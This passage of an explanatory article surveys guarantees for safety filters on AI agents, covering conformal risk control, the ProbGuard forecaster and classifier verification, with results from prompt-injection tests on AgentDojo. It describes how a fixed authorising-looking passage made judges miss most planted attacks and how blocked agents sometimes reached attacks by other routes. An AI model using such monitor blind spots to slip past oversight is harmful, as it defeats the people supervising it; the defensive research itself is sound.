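| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 27.39 |

Looking three steps ahead reduced violations by about 30% compared with one step, but looking four steps ahead took far too long for a controller that must act immediately. This computation time is one reason Ascari and colleagues learn an estimate of long-term safety instead of calculating it.

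R2-Guard reduces the computation by dividing its categories into groups that are only weakly related to each other. Twenty categories produce over a million worlds, but four groups of five produce only 4 × 32 = 128 in total. Kang and Li process the groups one after another in a probabilistic circuit, which cut the reasoning time from 0.11 to 0.006 seconds per prompt without lowering the average score. The speedup depends on ignoring links between groups, which could cause errors if a policy had important rules connecting categories in different groups.

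For most content policies, running the language model takes much longer than evaluating the logic. PL-Guard takes about 26 seconds per prompt with four propositions and about 32 seconds with 24 propositions. Drafting a reply takes about 12 seconds, and PL-Guard often drafts a second one, so ProbLog accounts for at most a small part of the total.

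## What guarantee remains when a fallible model supplies the facts?

If every fact is correct, a filter can enforce a suitable safety property without error. A learned labeller will sometimes be wrong, so a developer can usually establish at most a limit on how often violations get through.

### The best possible trade-off

A stricter filter misses fewer violations but wrongly blocks more permitted items. Suppose a judge rates emails as high, medium or low risk, and a developer checks the ratings against labelled emails:

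| Judge's rating | Share of violating emails | Share of permitted emails |
|---|---|---|
| high | 70% | 5% |
| medium | 25% | 15% |
| low | 5% | 80% |

If the filter blocks only high-risk emails, its miss rate is 30% and its false-block rate is 5%. If it blocks medium-risk emails as well, the rates are 5% and 20%. If it blocks a random half of the medium-risk emails along with the high-risk ones, the rates are 17.5% and 12.5%. The curve through all such points, called a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, gives the lowest possible false-block rate for each miss rate.

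A wrapper that uses only the judge's ratings cannot beat this curve, because however many rules it contains, it can only choose what share of the emails with each rating to block. Blocking high-risk emails catches 14 percentage points of violations for each point of false blocks, compared with 1.7 for medium-risk emails and 0.06 for low-risk ones. Blocking them in that order therefore gives the lowest miss rate for any given rate of false blocks, and the filters on the curve already do this. This result is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics, which Ray applies to filters for agents.

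More information can improve the curve, but only if the judge can use it. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of tool calls. The two calls in each pair were identical, but the instruction for one came from the user and the instruction for the other came from an untrusted tool's output. A judge that saw only the call could do no better than chance. When Ray included the source of the instruction, a judge with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised version a higher score in 116 pairs. A judge with 3 billion parameters did so in only 15 pairs and gave equal scores in the rest.

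Developers often summarise the curve as one number, the probability that a random violation scores higher than a random permitted item, but this can hide important differences. Three of Ray's judges had nearly equal values, about 0.81, but their curves differed at low false-block rates. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites a similar result for PrefixGuard, a monitor for agents, on four benchmarks. Even a monitor that ranks runs well may not give useful first alerts when false alarms must be rare. A single pair of error rates is also incomplete. PL-Guard gave fewer unsafe replies than a model judge but refused more safe requests, so it may have a better curve or may only be stricter.

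### How misses add up over a run

A filter for an agent makes many decisions in one run, and a single miss can be enough to cause harm. If the filter misses each violation with probability β, independently of the others, and the agent proposes H violations, the probability that at least one gets through is:

1 − (1 − β)^H

If the model misses 1% of violations, each miss is independent, and an agent attempts a violation at each of 50 steps, the probability that at least one gets past the filter is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If each step had only a 10% chance of being a violation, the probability would be about 5%.

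Misses may not be independent. If the agent proposes the same forbidden email 50 times and the judge always gives it the same score, either every attempt gets through or none does. With a 1% miss rate, the probability that at least one gets through therefore stays at 1%. In the worst case, no run contains more than one miss, and the probability is 50 × 1% = 50%. To keep the risk over 50 steps below 5% however the misses are related, a developer needs a miss rate below 0.1% per decision. On most ROC curves, such a low miss rate comes with a high false-block rate.

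### Choosing a threshold from labelled violations

Conformal risk control is a way to choose a threshold that keeps the miss rate below a target. Ray's version has three steps:

1. Collect *n* violations like those the filter will face, and have the judge score each one.
2. Choose a target miss rate, multiply it by *n* + 1, and round down to a whole number *k*.
3. Block everything that scores at least as high as the *k*th-lowest of these scores. If *k* is 0, block everything.

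With 99 violations and a target of 5%, *k* is 5. When a new violation from the same source is ranked with these 99, it is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places. It gets through only if it ranks in the bottom five, so the probability of a miss is 5%, or less if some scores are tied. This argument doesn't require the judge to be accurate or its scores to match real probabilities. If the judge is poor, the threshold will still meet the target, but the filter will block many permitted items.

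The 5% miss rate is an average over all the samples of violations that the developer might have collected. With only 19 violations, *k* is 1 and the threshold is the lowest score. The average miss rate is still 5%, but there is about a 38% chance that the developer's sample produces a threshold with a higher miss rate. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) also describes a stricter method, which keeps the error rate below the target for all but a small, chosen share of samples. To be 95% confident of a miss rate below 5%, a developer needs at least 59 labelled violations.

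Limiting the risk over a whole run takes more data. If the target for each decision is 0.1%, the developer needs at least 999 violations before *k* reaches 1. Ray shows that the developer can avoid needing so many by using complete runs as the labelled examples and counting a run as a miss if any violation in it gets through. Nineteen runs could then be enough for a 5% target, but they must resemble future runs as a whole.

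Schirmer and colleagues mainly tested the reverse procedure, which limits false alarms instead of misses. Their filter scores a reply or conversation after each step and raises an alarm when the safety score falls below the threshold. The false-alarm rate stayed within the limit, but the share of violations caught depended heavily on the classifier. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the study, reports that with a 20% limit, the filter caught about 99.5% of harmful outputs in a dataset its classifier was specially trained for. It caught only 32% in a dataset where it used the general-purpose classifier Llama Guard.

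A competing method that uses the whole history of scores caught 54% in the second dataset. This is consistent with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, because the lemma limits only how well the best rule for a given set of scores can perform, and a fixed threshold may be far from the best rule.

### Twenty-three judges and 132 instructions

In July 2026, Ray reported a test of conformal risk control with 23 judges. The test items were 97 legitimate user requests and 35 attackers' goals, which counted as violations. They came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers use planted instructions to try to hijack an agent. Ray repeatedly split the items in half, chose a threshold from one half and tested it on the other.

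At a 5% target, every judge's threshold blocked everything because each half contained only 17 or 18 violations, and a 5% target needs at least 19. More labelled violations would solve that problem.

At a 10% target, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations but wrongly blocked 78% of legitimate requests. Because *k* was 1, the threshold was the lowest score of any violation in the half used to set it, so a single harmless-looking violation was enough to pull it down. At a 20% target, the same judge missed 13.8% of violations, but the sample was so small that the true rate could be as high as 26%.

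These items were unusually hard to judge because the judges read instructions with no indication of who had given them, and some of the attackers' goals look innocent on their own. On a separate set of 60 tool calls, a 7-billion-parameter judge with a 10% target missed about 6% of violations and wrongly blocked only 3% of permitted calls. The smallest judge could meet the target only by blocking everything.

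### When new violations differ from the labelled ones

The bound depends on new violations resembling the labelled ones, and error rates can vary a lot between kinds of violation. Llama Guard 3 missed 15% of the violations among the 60 tool calls but 46% of those from AgentDojo. Its false-block rate was about 10% on both. A developer who measured the miss rate on the first set and then used the model on the second would get about three times as many misses as expected.

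Attackers can create this mismatch on purpose. Ray added a short, fixed passage to each of the 35 AgentDojo violations to make it look authorised. At a threshold of 0.5, this raised the miss rates of 8 of the 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points. Gemma-2-9B's rate rose from 23% to 80%. The results for the other three judges could have been due to chance. The same trick wouldn't affect the assistant's cap and revocation rules, because they don't use a judge.

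Ray proves that a guarantee can survive an attack if the developer knows the most that the attacker can add to the miss rate. If that is 2 percentage points, a developer who wants to limit the miss rate on a single decision to 5% can calibrate to 3%. If an attack adds 20 points, this adjustment cannot meet a 5% or 10% target. Ray measured the attack's effect at only one threshold, and stricter thresholds might be less vulnerable. But to rely on this, a developer would need a proven limit for every alteration the attacker might make, and Ray lists finding one for reworded text as an open problem.

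### Blocking changes what the agent does next

Tests on a fixed list of items leave out the agent's reaction to being blocked. To include it, Ray ran a small agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, through 949 AgentDojo episodes without a filter and then again with each of two filters:

| Filter | Tool calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| Strict, with a 3-billion-parameter judge | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |
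| Lenient, with a 7-billion-parameter judge | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |

The strict filter stopped most attacks, but it also interfered heavily with the agent's work. In the 560 episodes with office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a filter, it blocked 85% of calls and reduced task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. The lenient filter's overall effect on attacks was not statistically significant. A stronger agent would complete more tasks and might also be easier to hijack, so these percentages may not apply to current systems.

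Good offline results did not guarantee good results in these runs. None of the other 22 judges was clearly better than Gemma-2-9B at ranking the 132 instructions. But when Ray used Gemma-2-9B to filter the banking tasks, its strictest setting blocked 35% of calls and reduced successful attacks only from 12 to 9 out of 144.

In a second experiment, Ray compared runs of the same task with and without a filter. 34 attacks succeeded only when the strict filter was off, and 5 succeeded only when it was on. For the lenient filter, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray attributes the attacks that succeeded only with a filter on to the blocked agent trying something else, which can lead it into a different attack. Chance probably accounts for some of these cases, since 45 attacks succeeded against the unfiltered agent in the first experiment and 38 in the second, on the same tasks.

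Ray also proves that records of unfiltered runs aren't enough to determine how well a filter will perform. For example, suppose two agents, A and B, each make two proposals, and a judge gives every proposal the same score. Each agent's first proposal is a violation half the time. Without a filter, the second is always permitted, so the two agents' records look the same. After a block, A's second proposal is always permitted, but B's is a violation half the time. A filter that must let no violations through has to block both agents' first proposals, but only B's second. On average, it wrongly blocks 0.5 proposals per run for A and 1 for B.

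If a developer knows how the agent responds to blocks, they can calculate the best filter. Ray does this for a simple model in which a blocked agent tries once more. The second proposal's score is always the same, but it is a violation 60% of the time if the first proposal scored high and 2% of the time if the first scored low. With the risk limited to 5%, a filter that stores the first score wrongly blocks an average of 0.55 proposals per run. A filter that uses only the current score and the step number wrongly blocks 0.86, and one with a single fixed threshold wrongly blocks 1.14.

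### Predicting violations with a Markov chain

A developer has to learn a model of a real agent's behaviour from data. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. Each state is a combination of true-or-false facts, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". ProbGuard counts how often one state follows another in recorded runs. In one of the paper's examples, a household agent in the kitchen with the stove off turned the stove on at the next step in 31 of 184 cases, or about 17%. ProbGuard also adds one to the count of every physically possible transition, so that it doesn't treat a transition as impossible just because the recordings don't contain it.

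Suppose the rule is that the agent must not leave a lit stove unattended for more than ten minutes. When the stove is on and the agent is in the kitchen, it finishes and turns the stove off with probability 0.8, and leaves the room with probability 0.2. Once it has left, it comes back in time with probability 0.7 and stays away too long with probability 0.3. Let *k* and *a* now be the probabilities of an eventual violation from "in the kitchen" and "away":

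k = 0.2a

a = 0.3 + 0.7k

The solution is k ≈ 0.07 and a ≈ 0.35, so the probability of staying safe is 0.93 while the agent is in the kitchen and 0.65 once it has left. With a threshold of 0.9, ProbGuard would intervene as soon as the agent leaves, whereas an ordinary rule about the ten minutes would not yet apply.

Given enough recorded runs, ProbGuard's theory guarantees with high confidence that the calculated probability is within a chosen margin of the true one. With a margin of 0.05, for example, a calculated 0.93 would mean the true probability of staying safe is at least 0.88. This guarantee doesn't limit how often violations happen after ProbGuard intervenes. In its re-prompting mode, ProbGuard only adds a warning to the agent's prompt, which the agent may ignore. The Markov chain also comes from runs without warnings, so it may not describe how a warned agent behaves.

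The guarantee also assumes that the recorded facts contain everything relevant about the past. An agent that read a planted instruction ten steps ago may behave differently from one that didn't, and the chain can't represent that difference unless one of the facts records the reading.

Collecting enough runs is also difficult. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested ProbGuard on a simulated self-driving system with 30 recordings per scenario, which they say is far too few to certify the model. For driving, the formula for their most general guarantee would require over a hundred trillion observations of each state. A narrower guarantee that covers only the probability of reaching an unsafe state needs much less data.

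The uncertified models were still useful. The loosest of three thresholds caused no false alarms and gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds before a violation, but in three of the seven scenarios the warning came less than a second before. Stricter thresholds gave warnings up to 38.66 seconds ahead. In tests with household agents, stopping the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, compared with 65% for adding warnings to the prompt, but left more tasks unfinished.

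### Proofs about the classifier itself

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, try to prove that a classifier flags a whole region of harmful content. The classifiers they study first turn a prompt into a long list of numbers, its internal representation. The last step takes a weighted sum of these numbers and converts it into a score between 0 and 1. The proof covers only this last step.

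The researchers computed the representations of 10,000 prompts known to be toxic and drew a box around them. In the proof, this box stands for toxic content. If every point in the box scores above the threshold, the classifier will flag any prompt whose representation falls inside, including untested prompts.

Checking a box only requires finding its lowest-scoring point. Suppose a representation has only two numbers, with weights 2 and −1, and the box contains every point where the first number is between 1 and 3 and the second is between 0 and 2. The lowest total comes from the smallest first number and the largest second number, and is 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. The last step converts this total into a score of 0.5, so the whole box passes if the threshold is 0.48 but not if it is 0.80.

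Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. None of their boxes passed for any classifier, even when they drew smaller boxes around clusters of similar prompts. Yet in an ordinary test, the Llama classifier had flagged all 100 toxic prompts and only 3 of 100 harmless ones.

A box fails if it contains a single point that scores too low, even if that point doesn't correspond to any real text. The researchers therefore checked the prompts they had used to draw the boxes, and each classifier scored some of them at 0.07 or lower. These are real misses, but a box drawn around all the prompts includes them and was bound to fail. Running the classifier on the prompts would have revealed the same gap without a proof. Even a successful proof might not have covered much, since the single box for Llama contained only 23% of new toxic prompts.

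The researchers also fitted bell-shaped probability distributions to the same representations and calculated what share of each distribution scores above the threshold. The share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering BERT's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raised its share to 100%, but BERT then also flagged 59 of the 100 harmless test prompts. These shares describe the fitted distributions, which may not match real prompts well. With the threshold at 0.48, BERT flagged 86% of the toxic prompts in the ordinary test, far more than the 55% calculated from its distribution.

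### Comparing the three guarantees

| Method | What it guarantees | Main assumption | Result in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | an average miss rate below a target | new violations resemble the labelled ones | often met by blocking most or all items |
| ProbGuard | an accurate forecast of the risk | the recorded facts determine what the agent is likely to do next | too few recordings to certify the driving models |
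| Verifying the classifier | a high enough score for every point in a region | harmful text falls inside the region | no box passed |

None of these guarantees makes a filter sound. A proof about a box would come closest, because it would hold for every point inside, including any that an attacker chose. But it would not show which texts fall inside the box, so an attacker could look for a paraphrase that falls outside.

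A conformal bound holds only on average, but it applies to the filter's verdicts on real text, and the developer can compute it without access to the judge's internals. With too few labelled violations, the filter blocks everything, so the developer can easily see the problem. However, the method does not detect when a change in attackers' wording has invalidated the bound.

ProbGuard's guarantee is the most indirect, since an accurate forecast prevents harm only if the intervention works. It is also the only one of the three that covers an agent's future steps, which matters when the last chance to prevent a violation comes well before the violation. For a rule about a single message, such as the assistant's privacy rule, conformal risk control currently seems the most useful, provided nobody is trying to mislead the judge.
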